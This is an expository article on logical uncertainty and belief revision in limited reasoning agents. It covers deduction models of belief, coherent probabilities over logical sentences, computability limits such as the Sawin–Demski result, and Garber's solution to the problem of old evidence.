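# Logical uncertainty and belief revision in artificial agents: two problems that models of limited deduction leave open

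## Models of limited deduction and the two questions they leave open

Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows, which more thinking could remove without any new observation. Belief revision is the study of how an agent should change its beliefs when new information conflicts with them. Both subjects concern agents that reason with limited time and memory, and both are relevant to a family of formal models, most from the 1980s or later, in which an agent draws some of the consequences of its beliefs and misses others.

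### Logical omniscience

Those models began as a reaction to standard epistemic logic, the formal logic of knowledge and belief. In the semantics that Jaakko Hintikka set out in 1962, an agent believes a sentence when it is true in every possible world that the agent's information leaves open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) gives the example of Zoe, who hears a hen clucking in a yard she cannot see. A silent dog may be there too, so two worlds remain open to her, one with a hen and a dog and one with only a hen. She knows there is a hen in the yard because that is true in both worlds, but she does not know whether there is a dog.

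Suppose that Zoe believes φ, and that ψ follows logically from φ. Then φ is true in all her worlds, and ψ is true wherever φ is, so ψ is also true in all her worlds and she believes it. This holds even if deriving ψ from φ would take a mathematician a lifetime. She also believes every tautology, since tautologies are true in every world. This idealisation is usually called logical omniscience. Wooldridge, in *An Abstract General Model and Logic of Resource-Bounded Believers*, splits the problem into two parts. The agent believes every valid formula, and it believes all the logical consequences of its beliefs.

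No real agent comes near it. The computer scientist Kurt Konolige illustrated this with chess in a thesis abstract, which Bergman (1983) circulated in *Ph.D. Oral* before Konolige's examination at Stanford. The rules of chess determine whether White has a winning strategy, because they fix the whole tree of possible games. In the possible-worlds model, anyone who knows the rules therefore knows the answer, but a child who has just learned them clearly doesn't.

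Smaller cases show the same thing. Kaplan and Schubert (2000), in *A computational model of belief*, observe that most people, asked whether 12 is prime, will claim to have already known the answer, even if they had never considered the question. Asked whether 97 is prime, they stop to think, and then say they worked it out. But a good model must still allow some inferences. Someone who believes that Fido is a terrier and that terriers are dogs surely believes that Fido is a dog, and Kaplan and Schubert complain that many logics designed to avoid omniscience can no longer predict even that.

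### Konolige's deduction model

Konolige (1983), in *A Deductive Model of Belief*, dropped possible worlds and modelled the believer's inference machinery directly. His deduction structure is a pair

d = (Δ, ρ)

in which Δ is a base set of sentences in the agent's internal language and ρ is a set of inference rules. Each rule takes a fixed, finite number of premises and is an effectively computable function of them. Write Δ ⊢ρ φ when there is a proof of φ from Δ that uses only rules in ρ. The agent's beliefs are then everything it can reach in this way:

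close(d) = { φ : Δ ⊢ρ φ }

and "the agent believes φ" is true exactly when φ belongs to close(d). The rules need not be complete, meaning that they need not suffice to derive every logical consequence of the base. Konolige proved that the possible-worlds model is a special case of his own. Where the rules are incomplete, the agent derives, as Konolige (1984), in *A Deduction Model Of Belief and Its Logics*, puts it, "some (but not necessarily all)" of the consequences.

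Take a maintenance robot with two base beliefs:

- R → H: if the pump is running, the gauge reads high.
- ¬H: the gauge does not read high.

Its only rule is modus ponens, which yields B from A and A → B. The robot cannot apply this rule to its first belief because it does not have R, so close(d) contains only the two sentences it started from. Those sentences imply that the pump is not running, but the robot does not believe this. If we added modus tollens, which yields ¬A from A → B and ¬B, a single application would put ¬R in the closure.

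Other models put the limit elsewhere. Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) keeps the possible worlds and adds a filter, so that the agent explicitly believes only those of its implicit beliefs that it is also aware of. The modeller stipulates what the agent is aware of, whereas Song (2022) computes it from the agent's explicit beliefs. Step-logics put the limit in time. In Jago's *Rule-based and Resource-bounded*, the agent fires one rule per cycle. It starts out believing that Jones has spent over 1,000 and that an iBook and a pair of sunglasses are products, and it has rules that make big spenders premium customers and give premium customers ten per cent off each product. It can conclude that Jones gets his discount on the iBook after two cycles, and it must have done so after three, depending on which product it takes first. The agent has all the rules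 it needs, so if it does not believe in the discount after one cycle, that is only because it has not had time to apply them.

Kaplan and Schubert replace the rules with a program, which they call a belief machine. A function TELL takes the machine's state and a new sentence and returns the next state. A function ASK takes a state and a sentence and returns yes or no, always in finite time. The agent believes every sentence for which ASK returns yes. This model and Konolige's each cover some agents that the other does not, but Kaplan and Schubert argue that the agents that only Konolige's covers are mathematical constructions that nobody could implement as a program. For instance, if an agent's rules are complete for first-order logic, no program can decide in every case whether a sentence belongs to close(d).

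The main complaint against the deduction model, which Wooldridge calls its most significant problem, is that it still describes too strong a reasoner. The agent may have few rules, but it applies them without limit, so a belief derived in a billion steps counts the same as one derived in a single step. A chess player who can see a forced mate in two has some rule for reasoning backwards from the end of a game, and that rule, applied often enough, gives the value of the opening position. The modeller must either take away a rule that the player evidently uses or build some count of steps into the rules themselves. Drapkin and Perlis, in *Step-Logics*, object that Konolige ignores the effort of deduction, and they describe two agents who are both asked to find out whether C is true. Each works out that the other can derive C and relaxes, wrongly assuming that the other has already done it.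 A model that treats being able to derive C as the same thing as having derived it cannot represent their mistake.

The objection is a good one, and step-logics and belief machines largely answer it. They help less with two other problems, which would remain even if a model described exactly which inferences an agent makes and when.

### How confident should the agent be?

For any sentence φ, the closure of a deduction structure may contain φ, ¬φ, both, or neither. Every sentence that the agent has not settled falls under "neither", and the model does not distinguish further among these sentences.

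Suppose that an agent wants to know whether a certain number of about a hundred digits is prime. *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning* (2017) is one of several works to point out that people readily assign probabilities to such questions, and it mentions the prime number theorem as a source for them. The theorem implies that roughly one number in ln n is prime near n, or about one in 230 near 10^100. The agent notices that the number is odd, which doubles the probability to about one in 115. Then the number passes Fermat's test, a quick calculation that every prime passes and very few composite numbers do, and it would be reasonable to bet heavily that the number is prime. The deduction model loses these changes in probability, because it keeps the sentence under "neither" as long as the agent has not proved or disproved it.

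*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes logical uncertainty from the familiar kind using the example of a computer whose program we know. We may be unsure of its output because its input depends on a coin toss that we did not see, and then we can find out only by looking at the coin. Or we may be unsure because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, which we could work out by thinking alone but have not.

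The obvious remedy is to give each sentence a probability. Degrees of belief are coherent when they obey the probability axioms: every number lies between 0 and 1, logical truths get 1, and when two sentences cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. It follows that logically equivalent sentences get the same number. It also follows that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, since B can be true together with A or without it:

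Pr(B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B and not A) ≥ Pr(A)

Let φ be the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. The digits of π can be calculated, so if φ is true, it follows from the axioms of arithmetic, which the agent takes for granted. Every sentence then implies φ, including "1 + 1 = 2", so Pr(φ) ≥ Pr(1 + 1 = 2) = 1, and a coherent agent must be certain that the digit is a 7. If φ is false, the same argument applied to its negation gives Pr(φ) = 0. Before doing the calculation, any sensible person would give φ a probability of about one in ten, which is incoherent in both cases. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to I. J. Good in 1950.

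The probability axioms make no allowance for whether the agent has noticed that "1 + 1 = 2" implies φ. A cleverer program could not avoid this problem, because, as *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes, no computable probability distribution is consistent with a sufficiently rich theory. Ordinary probability therefore does not fill the gap in the deduction model, since it reintroduces logical omniscience as a requirement on the agent's probabilities.

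The classic argument against giving up coherence, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is based on the Dutch book, a set of bets that are each fair by the agent's own probabilities but together lose money however things turn out. Suppose an agent gives probability 0.1 to φ and 0.8 to its negation. It will think it fair to sell one ticket for 10 cents that pays a dollar if φ is true, and another for 80 cents that pays a dollar if φ is false. It collects 90 cents but must pay out a dollar either way.

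That looks like a real defect in the agent. But by the same standard, it is also a defect to give φ and its negation the reasonable probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. If the digit is a 7, a bookmaker who buys the first ticket for 10 cents is certain to make 90 cents, because the digit could not have been anything else. If it is not a 7, the bookmaker sells that ticket to the agent and keeps the 10 cents. The two losses do not seem equally damning, because a bookmaker can exploit the first agent just by seeing that φ and its negation cannot both be false, but must compute 87,653 digits of π to exploit the second.

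A more modest standard is calibration. An agent is calibrated when, of the statements to which it gives probability p, a proportion of about p are true. An agent that gives 10% to "this digit is a 7" for each of ten thousand distant digits of π should be well calibrated, since about a tenth of the digits are 7s as far as anyone can tell, even though it is incoherent about each one. Limited agents can therefore hope to be calibrated, but calibration alone is too easy a standard. An agent that gives 50% to every sentence is perfectly calibrated over any list that pairs each sentence with its negation, yet it is no surer that 1 + 1 = 2 than that 1 + 1 = 3. A standard for limited agents must therefore also keep some of the requirements of coherence.

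### Which beliefs should the agent give up?

The second difficulty arises when the robot learns something that conflicts with its beliefs. A technician reports that the pump is running, and the robot adds R to its base. Modus ponens now yields H, so the closure contains both H and ¬H. If the rules were complete, the robot would believe every sentence, because every sentence follows from a contradiction.

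Dropping any one of the three base beliefs would restore consistency. The technician may be mistaken, the gauge may be broken, or a running pump may not always drive the gauge up. Konolige's model doesn't specify which belief to drop. Kaplan and Schubert point out that an agent in a deduction structure can learn only by adding a sentence to its base, and that the structure "cannot describe how an agent chooses which beliefs to retract". Any base is permissible, even one that contains both a sentence and its negation. Jago's rule-firing agents also only accumulate beliefs and never revise them, whether or not those beliefs are consistent.

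In a belief machine, the missing policy would be part of TELL, which has a value for every sentence, including those that contradict what the machine has already accepted. Kaplan and Schubert describe an example machine that keeps its beliefs in the order in which it learned them and can revise them when a new input conflicts with the old. But they leave the choice of TELL to whoever builds the machine. Their formal constraints, such as the requirement that the order of inputs should not matter when the inputs are compatible, serve to guarantee that one agent can predict another's beliefs by simulating it, and many policies satisfy them, including bad ones. The robot could therefore trust its technician over its gauge, but it would take a theory of revision to determine whether it should.

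Such a theory must first specify whether the agent revises a belief set or a belief base. A belief set contains all its own logical consequences, while a belief base is a set of explicitly held sentences, usually finite, that need not contain what follows from them. Konolige's Δ is a belief base, and its closure under the agent's deduction rules amounts to a belief set only when those rules are complete. If the robot's beliefs form a belief set, giving up R → H also requires giving up enough other sentences that the rest no longer imply R → H, and there may be many ways to do that.

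Both questions have rival answers. On confidence, one school treats a single coherent probability distribution over all sentences as the ideal and looks for computable ways to approach it. Another requires coherence only among the logical relations the agent has noticed, and others propose building estimates from explicit heuristics and limits on computation. The best-known theory of revision is AGM, after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson (1985), in which the agent keeps as much of its belief set as it can. Some competing theories work with belief bases and the reasons behind each belief. Others, such as active logic, which grew out of step-logic, let the agent repair contradictions one at a time as it encounters them.

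## Beliefs about logic as one coherent probability distribution

A limited agent cannot be coherent, but it might still aim for a single coherent distribution over all sentences. Garrabrant and colleagues credit the logician Haim Gaifman with first stating the idea formally, in 1964.

Coherence now depends on a background theory T, which we can take to be Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. In *Inductive Coherence*, Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016) state the probability axioms in terms of what T proves. A coherent P has P(φ) = 1 whenever T proves φ, and P(φ ∨ ψ) = P(φ) + P(ψ) whenever T proves that φ and ψ are not both true.

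Gaifman showed that every such P is a weighted mixture of complete theories. A complete theory extends T without contradiction and contains, for each sentence, either that sentence or its negation. P(φ) is the total weight of the complete theories that contain φ. Suppose the language could express only two claims, A and B, and the agent gives weight 0.4 to the theory in which both are true, 0.1 to the one in which only A is true, 0.2 to the one in which only B is true, and 0.3 to the one in which neither is. Its probability is 0.5 for A and 0.6 for B. If it learns that A implies B, it removes the theory in which only A is true and scales up the other three weights so that they add up to 1. The probability of B rises to 2/3, and the probability of A falls to 4/9.

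This is ordinary Bayesian updating, which is a large part of the view's appeal. Lopez-Wild (2024), in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*, identifies two norms that most Bayesians accept: an agent's beliefs should form a probability function, and the agent should update them by conditioning on what it learns. Both norms apply unchanged to mathematics, so uncertainty about an unproved conjecture is held to the same standard as uncertainty about an unseen coin flip.

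The mixture also shows why a coherent agent is safe from Dutch books. Suppose a bookmaker offers the agent several bets at the agent's own prices. Each bet's average payoff over the complete theories, using the agent's weights, equals its price, so the whole package breaks even on average. The package therefore cannot lose money in every complete theory, as a Dutch book would.

The drawback, as with the digits of π, is that the ideal agent has nothing left to work out. It can be uncertain only about sentences that PA can neither prove nor refute. P describes the beliefs an agent might have after thinking forever, so only the approximations can be useful to a limited agent.

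### Demski's random theories

Demski (2012), in *Logical Prior Probability*, constructs one such distribution by building a theory at random:

1. Draw a sentence from a random grammar, which picks each symbol with a fixed probability, so that short sentences tend to come up more often than long ones.
2. Keep the sentence if it is consistent with everything kept so far. Otherwise discard it.
3. Repeat without end.

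The probability of φ is the chance that the procedure ever keeps φ. Theorems get probability 1, because the grammar eventually produces every sentence and a theorem contradicts nothing the procedure could have kept. For any other φ, the sentences kept so far cannot rule out both φ and its negation, so the procedure eventually keeps one and rejects the other. It therefore ends up with a complete theory, and the random draws determine how probable each such theory is.

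For a small example, suppose the grammar produces only A, ¬A, B and ¬B, each with probability 1/4, and the procedure starts with A → B already accepted. If A comes first, B must follow. If ¬B comes first, ¬A must follow. If B comes first, A and ¬A are equally likely, and if ¬A comes first, B and ¬B are equally likely. In total, A has probability 3/8 and B has probability 5/8, so B is at least as probable as A, as coherence requires. If the procedure had started with nothing accepted and the agent had conditioned on A → B afterwards, the probabilities would have been 1/3 and 2/3. Both pairs are coherent, because coherence allows many distributions. Here, the designer chooses among them by setting the grammar and the starting point.

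No program can carry out step 2 as it stands, because no general method decides whether a set of sentences is consistent. Demski replaces the consistency check with a search for contradictions that lasts a limited time t. To estimate P(A), his program adds random sentences to a list, removes the latest one whenever the search finds a contradiction, and stops when A or ¬A is on the list. It records which of the two came up, raises t by one and starts again with an empty list. The proportion of runs that end in A converges to P(A). A long enough search will find the contradiction in any inconsistent list, so as t grows, lists with undetected contradictions account for a shrinking share of the runs.

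The version in *Inductive Coherence* draws computer programs instead of single sentences, and accepts or rejects all of a program's output together. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* describes a computable approximation that searches for contradictions for up to 2↑↑t steps at stage t, where 2↑↑t is an exponential tower of t twos. The limit is 65,536 steps at stage 4 and a number with 19,729 digits at stage 5, so nobody intends to run the approximation.

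Demski thinks that approximations like his behave sensibly when they have to stop early. Suppose a general statement follows from what the agent knows, but only by a proof too long to find in the time available. The program then treats the statement like any unproved conjecture, and the statement's probability tends to rise as the agent confirms more instances. Demski says he cannot make this precise without further assumptions, and he concedes that the probability need not approach 1, however many instances the agent sees.

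### Gaifman's condition

Gaifman's 1964 paper contains a further condition that removes this last defect. Let ψ(x) be some property of numbers. The condition is

P(∃x ψ(x)) = sup over n of P(ψ(0) ∨ ψ(1) ∨ … ∨ ψ(n))

so the probability that some number has the property is the least upper bound, or supremum, of the probabilities of the finite disjunctions. Applied to negations, it makes P(∀x ψ(x)) the limit of the probabilities of longer and longer finite conjunctions.

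To see what this does for learning, number the swans 0, 1, 2 and so on, and give probability 0.1 to the hypothesis that all of them are white. After the agent has seen n white swans,

P(all white | first n white) = P(all white) / P(first n white)

Under Gaifman's condition, the denominator falls towards the numerator, so the ratio approaches 1. If each swan is white with probability 1/2 when the hypothesis is false, ten white swans raise the agent's confidence from 10% to about 99%. Without the condition, a coherent agent could assign another 0.1 of probability to the possibility that swans 0, 1, 2 and so on are all white but some other swan is not. The denominator would then never fall below 0.2, and the agent would never become more than 50% confident, however many white swans it saw. The axioms of PA allow this possibility because they have models that contain extra "numbers" beyond 0,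 1, 2 and the rest.

In *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (2012), Hutter, Lloyd and colleagues look for a distribution that can learn in this way. They work in higher-order logic, which can quantify over functions and properties as well as individuals. They want the distribution to agree with the agent's knowledge base, allow a consistent inference procedure, and reduce to ordinary deduction when the probabilities are 0 and 1. It should also permit Bayesian induction, learn in the limit and confirm universal hypotheses.

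Hutter and colleagues translate the list into technical requirements, chiefly Gaifman's condition and a principle they name after the nineteenth-century economist Antoine Augustin Cournot. As they use it, Cournot's principle is that whatever is possible gets a probability above zero, since no evidence can raise a Bayesian's probability from zero. The strong form of the principle covers every sentence that has a model, and it conflicts with Gaifman's condition. An example is the sentence "some number encodes a proof of 0 = 1 from the axioms of PA". PA refutes this for each particular number, so the sentence must have probability 0 under Gaifman's condition. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem PA cannot refute the sentence itself, so it has a model, and its probability must be above 0 under the strong principle. Hutter and colleagues therefore settle for a weaker form of the principle,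 and they prove that distributions meeting all their criteria exist.

In 2013, Will Sawin and Demski proved a result that, as Garrabrant and colleagues note, means the proposal has no computable approximation. The result concerns two kinds of arithmetical sentence. A Π1 sentence claims that every number has some property that a computer can check one number at a time, as in Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A Π2 sentence claims that for every x there is a y that stands in some checkable relation to it, as in the twin prime conjecture that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by two. According to the abstract in MIRI's *New report* (2014), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, it might seem reasonable that an agent who sees more and more instances of a true Π1 sentence should approach certainty that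 it is true. Sawin and Demski showed that a computable process with this property, and some plausible coherence properties, must end up giving arbitrarily low probabilities to some true Π2 sentences.

A short argument shows why. Suppose that a program's estimates converge to a coherent P that gives 1 to every true Π1 sentence.

1. If a Π2 sentence is false, some particular x has no matching y. That is a true Π1 sentence, so P gives it 1, and P gives the false Π2 sentence 0.
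2. Now suppose that every true Π2 sentence got at least 0.01. We could run the program on any Π2 sentence and guess "true" whenever the current estimate was above 0.005 and "false" otherwise. Our guesses would always settle on the right answer eventually.
3. It is a standard theorem of computability theory that no program can do this for all Π2 sentences. So some true ones get less than 0.01, and the same argument works for any other threshold above zero.

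Gaifman's condition would require every true Π2 sentence to have probability 1 once the agent accepts the axioms of arithmetic, so no program can approach a distribution that satisfies it. A program can approach Demski's prior only because, under that prior, confirming the instances of a universal statement does not always bring the statement's probability to 1.

### Probability that collapses into truth

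Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026) prove in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* that under Gaifman's condition, the probabilities cannot be defined in the language of arithmetic, which is a stronger limitation than being uncomputable. The title refers to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who wanted a logic of induction with a language rich enough for science and probabilities that were in some sense accessible.

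They start from a framework that Gaifman and Marc Snir published in 1982, which adds empirical vocabulary, such as "swan n is white", to the language of arithmetic. The numbers are always 0, 1, 2 and so on, and a sentence gets probability 1 if it is true however we interpret the empirical words. So every arithmetical truth gets probability 1, and every arithmetical falsehood gets 0. Suppose that a formula of arithmetic defined P by giving, for each φ and each n, an approximation to P(φ) that is within 2⁻ⁿ of it. We could then write another formula, "for every n, the nth approximation is within 2⁻ⁿ of 1", and among arithmetical sentences it would pick out exactly the true ones. Alfred Tarski proved that no formula of arithmetic can do this, because we could use such a formula to construct a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true.

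It may look as though the framework causes the problem by stipulating certainty about arithmetic. So Mercier and colleagues drop the stipulation, require certainty only about what PA proves, and keep additivity and Gaifman's condition. P still gives 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. The proof adds quantifiers one layer at a time:

1. PA proves or refutes every claim that a bounded calculation can check, such as "17 and 19 are both prime". P therefore gives all of these the right value.
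2. Put "there is an x such that" in front of a claim of this kind. If the result is true, PA proves one of its instances and P gives it 1. If it is false, every instance has probability 0. A finite disjunction of instances is at most as probable as the sum of their probabilities, which is 0, and the supremum of a row of zeros is 0.
3. Since P(¬φ) = 1 − P(φ), the negations of these sentences also get the right values. That covers "for every x", which means the same as "there is no x such that not".
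4. Put another "there is an x such that" in front and repeat the reasoning of step 2. A true sentence has an instance that already gets 1, and a false one has only instances that get 0.

Every sentence contains finitely many quantifiers, so the argument reaches all of them. (The published theorem has a product in its additivity condition, evidently a misprint for the sum. Its proof also treats step 2 as a matter of what PA can prove, although the false sentences need Gaifman's condition.)

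An agent with these probabilities would assign probability 1 to the twin prime conjecture if it is true and 0 if it is false, even if PA could neither prove nor refute it. This is worse than logical omniscience, because the agent would also know truths it could not prove.

Gaifman and Snir proposed a way round the definability problem. In their distributions, the probabilities of simple empirical sentences, such as "swan 3 is white and swan 5 is not", determine all the others, so they counted a distribution as definable when the probabilities it gives those sentences are definable. Mercier and colleagues reply that such sentences contain no arithmetic apart from the names of numbers, whereas the point of including arithmetic was to express richer hypotheses. This reply seems decisive for logical uncertainty, because the sentences that Gaifman and Snir leave out are the ones the agent is unsure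 about.

### Provability in place of truth

Without Gaifman's condition, Mercier and colleagues find definable distributions that are coherent with respect to PA. They start from the theorems of PA and go through all the sentences of the language in order, adding each one unless the collection so far refutes it, in which case they add its negation. The result is a complete theory, and assigning 1 to its members and 0 to all other sentences gives a coherent distribution.

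Bayesian updating cannot change a distribution whose probabilities are all 0 or 1. Mercier and colleagues therefore build several theories from different empirical starting points and average them. For example, one theory might start from "swan 1 is white" and another from its negation, with half the weight on each. The averaged distribution then gives "swan 1 is white" a probability of 1/2, which conditioning can change.

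A program can approach these probabilities by assuming that a sentence has no refutation until it finds one. It then corrects its answer for that sentence and rechecks the later ones. The answer for any given sentence changes only finitely many times, so it eventually settles, but we can't tell whether the latest correction was the last. Functions of this kind are called computable in the limit, or Δ2.

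Mercier and colleagues also prove that we cannot do better, because no program can calculate a coherent P to any accuracy we like. Suppose one could. It could then go through the list of sentences again and, for each φ, choose either φ or ¬φ so that the conjunction of all the choices so far has positive probability. At least one option always works, because the probabilities of the two extended conjunctions add up to that of the previous conjunction. The program can find it by calculating more and more accurately until one of the values is clearly above zero. An inconsistent conjunction would have probability 0, so the choices form a complete and consistent extension of PA. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem implies that no program can produce such an extension.

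A program that only gives lower bounds, such as "the probability is at least 0.3", and improves them over time would not help. A lower bound on P(¬φ) gives an upper bound on P(φ), so if the lower bounds converged to the right probability for every sentence, we could calculate P after all.

This is why no error bound is available at any finite stage. If the program could also compute a bound on its current error, and that bound shrank to zero, we could run it until the bound was as small as we liked. We would then have computed P, which is impossible. The same argument applies to every coherent distribution over the sentences of arithmetic, so none has an approximation with such a bound. Mercier and colleagues conclude that for finite beings "a miss here is as good as a mile".

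### An uncomputable ideal as a guide

Defenders of the ideal can reply that theorists often learn from ideals that nobody can compute. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of Ray Solomonoff's universal semimeasure, introduced in the 1960s, which predicts a sequence by weighing all the programs that might have produced it. No program can compute it, but it is a formal model of good prediction, and they propose that logically uncertain reasoners should copy its successes. Hutter and colleagues likewise work out their theory first and discuss only briefly how autonomous agents might approximate it. Statisticians, too, routinely use methods whose guarantees hold only in the limit.

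Mercier and colleagues answer the point about statistics by saying that a sensible scientist trusts a large-sample method on a finite sample only if it converges at a reasonable rate, and the theory behind such methods often establishes such a rate. Solomonoff's semimeasure predicts as well as any computable predictor, up to a constant amount of error, and a limited agent can aim at something similar by trying to do as well as predictors with similar limits. Coherence only lets us compare the agent with one that has finished thinking, not with other limited agents.

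The missing error bound makes this a practical problem. If we replaced the first billion estimates that Demski's program makes for some difficult theorem with 0.01, the altered program would still converge to the same coherent distribution, so it would be as good as the original if convergence were the only test. *Inductive Coherence* makes essentially this complaint, that an approximation can give a theorem any probability until it finds the proof. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a reasoner who, until a program has run, is 100% sure that it will output 0 on a certain input and also 100% sure that it will output 1, which coherence in the limit permits. Coherence in the limit therefore doesn't determine which of two agents has the better beliefs when they have to act. Early beliefs may also depend on which proofs somebody has chosen to show the agents.

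Still, the ideal identifies the logical relations that an agent's probabilities should respect in the end. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues use it this way and add a requirement about timing. If a fast program (one that runs in polynomial time) can list an infinite sequence of triples of sentences, and PA proves that exactly one sentence in each triple is true, then the probabilities an inductively coherent agent gives the nth triple at stage n must approach a total of 1 as n grows. This must hold even if the proofs get longer so quickly that the agent could not have found them by then. It follows that if a fast program lists only theorems, the agent's probability for the nth theorem at stage n must approach 1. They also modify Demski's procedure to meet the requirement, which rules out the agent that stays sure of both outputs on input after input. But the requirement is again about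 the long run and does not guarantee anything about any particular triple, and a single estimate may take exponential time or longer.

The defenders are therefore right that a coherent distribution can guide an agent towards the right relations among its beliefs, but some other principle must determine how soon the agent's beliefs should satisfy those relations. Mercier and colleagues themselves suggest weakening the ideal. Instead of certainty about every theorem, it would require only that P(B | A, A → B) = 1, so that an agent that has learned both A and that A implies B is certain of B.

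## Coherence only among the logical relations an agent has noticed

An agent that has proved that A implies B should not give A a higher probability than B. If A implies B but the agent has not proved it, giving A a higher probability is less clearly a mistake. Several philosophers and statisticians think it is not a mistake, because an agent's probabilities need to respect only the logical relations the agent has established.

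Suppose that an agent gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.5, and treats the two as independent. It then gives 0.3 to "both are true", 0.3 to "only A is true", 0.2 to "only B is true" and 0.2 to "neither is true". When it proves that A implies B, it removes the case in which only A is true and divides the other three numbers by their sum, 0.7:

P(A) = 0.3 / 0.7 ≈ 0.43

P(B) = (0.3 + 0.2) / 0.7 ≈ 0.71

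A loses probability because half of its support came from a case the agent now knows is impossible. Defenders of the single ideal distribution would do the same arithmetic, but would add that the agent had been incoherent all along, since it gave 0.3 to a logical impossibility. On the more lenient view, the agent was coherent before and after the proof.

### What to relax

In *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* (1950), the statistician I. J. Good proposed judging a person's coherence relative to what they know about logic. In later work, including a 1977 paper on computer chess, he described probabilities that change through thinking alone. The philosopher Daniel Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983), calls this the evolving probability model. He takes it to weaken the status of the axioms, so that a rational agent need only try to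 become as coherent as it can. He objects that the theorems of probability would then apply only at the end of inquiry.

Ian Hacking's *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability* (1967) weakens the notion of possibility so that a case is possible for an agent unless the agent knows that it is not. A logical truth therefore needs to have probability 1 only if the agent knows it is true, and the addition rule applies to two sentences only if the agent knows that they cannot both be true. An agent may know A and know that A implies B, but still not know B, because it has never combined the two.

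Haim Gaifman's 1964 paper began the search for an ideal probability distribution over all sentences. In 2004 he took a more modest approach, assigning probabilities to a limited set of arithmetical sentences and requiring them to respect only the logical relations that the agent can derive without leaving that set. The agent can therefore ignore a relation that can be derived only by a long proof that uses sentences outside the set.

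Hacking's change explains why the two Dutch books about a digit of π do not count equally against the agents. The agent that gives 0.1 to "the digit is a 7" and 0.8 to its negation loses money in every case it regards as possible, whereas the agent that gives 0.1 and 0.9 loses only in the case that is actually true.

An argument from accuracy leads to the same conclusion. An agent's inaccuracy can be measured by adding up the squared differences between its probabilities and the truth values (1 for true, 0 for false). The first agent's inaccuracy is 1.45 if the digit is a 7 and 0.05 if it is not. Probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85 would have lowered these to 1.445 and 0.045. No alternative to the second agent's 0.1 and 0.9 is more accurate in both cases, so that agent could find a sure improvement only by working out the digit.

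### The problem of old evidence

Garber came to the subject through a problem in the philosophy of science. On the standard Bayesian account, as Eells states it in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, evidence E confirms a theory T for a person if and only if

Pr(T | E) > Pr(T)

Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that scientists often argue for new theories from facts that everyone already knows. In 1915, Albert Einstein supported his theory of gravitation by showing that it explained an anomaly in the orbit of Mercury, which astronomers had established more than half a century earlier. But if the evidence E is already certain, then Pr(E) = 1 and Pr(T | E) = Pr(T) for any theory T, so the anomaly could not have confirmed Einstein's theory.

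Garber separates two questions. The first is why we still count the anomaly as good evidence today, when citing it no longer makes anybody more confident. He thinks we can answer this by asking how much the anomaly would have raised our confidence if we had not known about it. But this does not explain how Einstein's confidence could have risen in 1915, which is the second question. Garber's answer is that Einstein learned that his theory implied the anomaly. If Einstein had built the theory to fit Mercury's orbit and had known from the start that it did, he would have had nothing to learn. A logically omniscient scientist is always in that position, because such a scientist sees all the consequences of a theory as soon as anyone proposes it.

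The calculation with A and B cannot represent this discovery. It conditions on "if A then B", understood as "not A, or B". If B is certain, so is this sentence, and conditioning on it changes nothing. Even if B is uncertain, conditioning on the sentence can never raise the probability of A, because it only removes possibilities in which A is true.

Garber argues that evolving probabilities do no better. When the agent proves that A implies B, the model requires it to set P(B | A) to 1 and restore coherence. If B was already certain, P(B | A) was already 1, so nothing changes. Otherwise, the requirement doesn't determine how the probability of A should change. In the example above, the agent could lower it to 0.3, leave it at 0.6 or raise it to 0.8, as long as it adjusted the probability of B to match.

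### Implication as a sentence one can learn

Garber's solution is to write "A implies B" as a separate sentence, A ⊢ B, and treat it as atomic, so its internal structure does not affect the probability function. He compares the result to a hand-held calculator rather than a robot that reasons in a complete language of science. A scientist enters only the few hypotheses, observations and implications that matter to the problem. The possible worlds are all the ways of assigning true or false to these atomic sentences. Since A ⊢ B is false in some of them, a coherent agent can be uncertain about it.

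So far, nothing makes A ⊢ B behave like an implication. Garber therefore adds the condition

P(A & B & A ⊢ B) = P(A & A ⊢ B)

which gives probability 0 to any world where A and A ⊢ B are true but B is false. An agent that is certain of A and of A ⊢ B must then be certain of B. This is essentially the requirement that Mercier and colleagues later suggested in place of certainty about every theorem.

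Garber proves that an agent can satisfy the condition without being logically omniscient. There is a coherent distribution that satisfies it and leaves the agent uncertain about every implication between the ordinary sentences of the language, except implications from a tautology to a contradiction, which must have probability 0.

He also gives a numerical example of old evidence. The agent is certain of e and divides its probability as follows:

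- h is true and implies e: 0.3
- h is true and does not imply e: 0.1
- h is false and implies e: 0.1
- h is false and does not imply e: 0.5

The hypothesis h starts with probability 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the agent proves that h implies e, only the first and third cases remain, and the probability of h rises to 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.75. In general, the proof raises the probability of h exactly when the agent thinks the implication is more likely if h is true (0.75 in this example) than if h is false (about 0.17).

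The same treatment shows that the earlier result of 0.43 and 0.71 depends on an assumption. Before the proof, the agent must divide each of its four cases between worlds where A ⊢ B is true and worlds where it is false. Here are two ways to do so:

| Case | Probability before the proof | Part with A ⊢ B, even split | Part with A ⊢ B, uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both true | 0.3 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
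| Only A true | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Only B true | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Neither true | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Total | 1 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| A after the proof | | 0.43 | 0.71 |
| B after the proof | | 0.71 | 0.90 |

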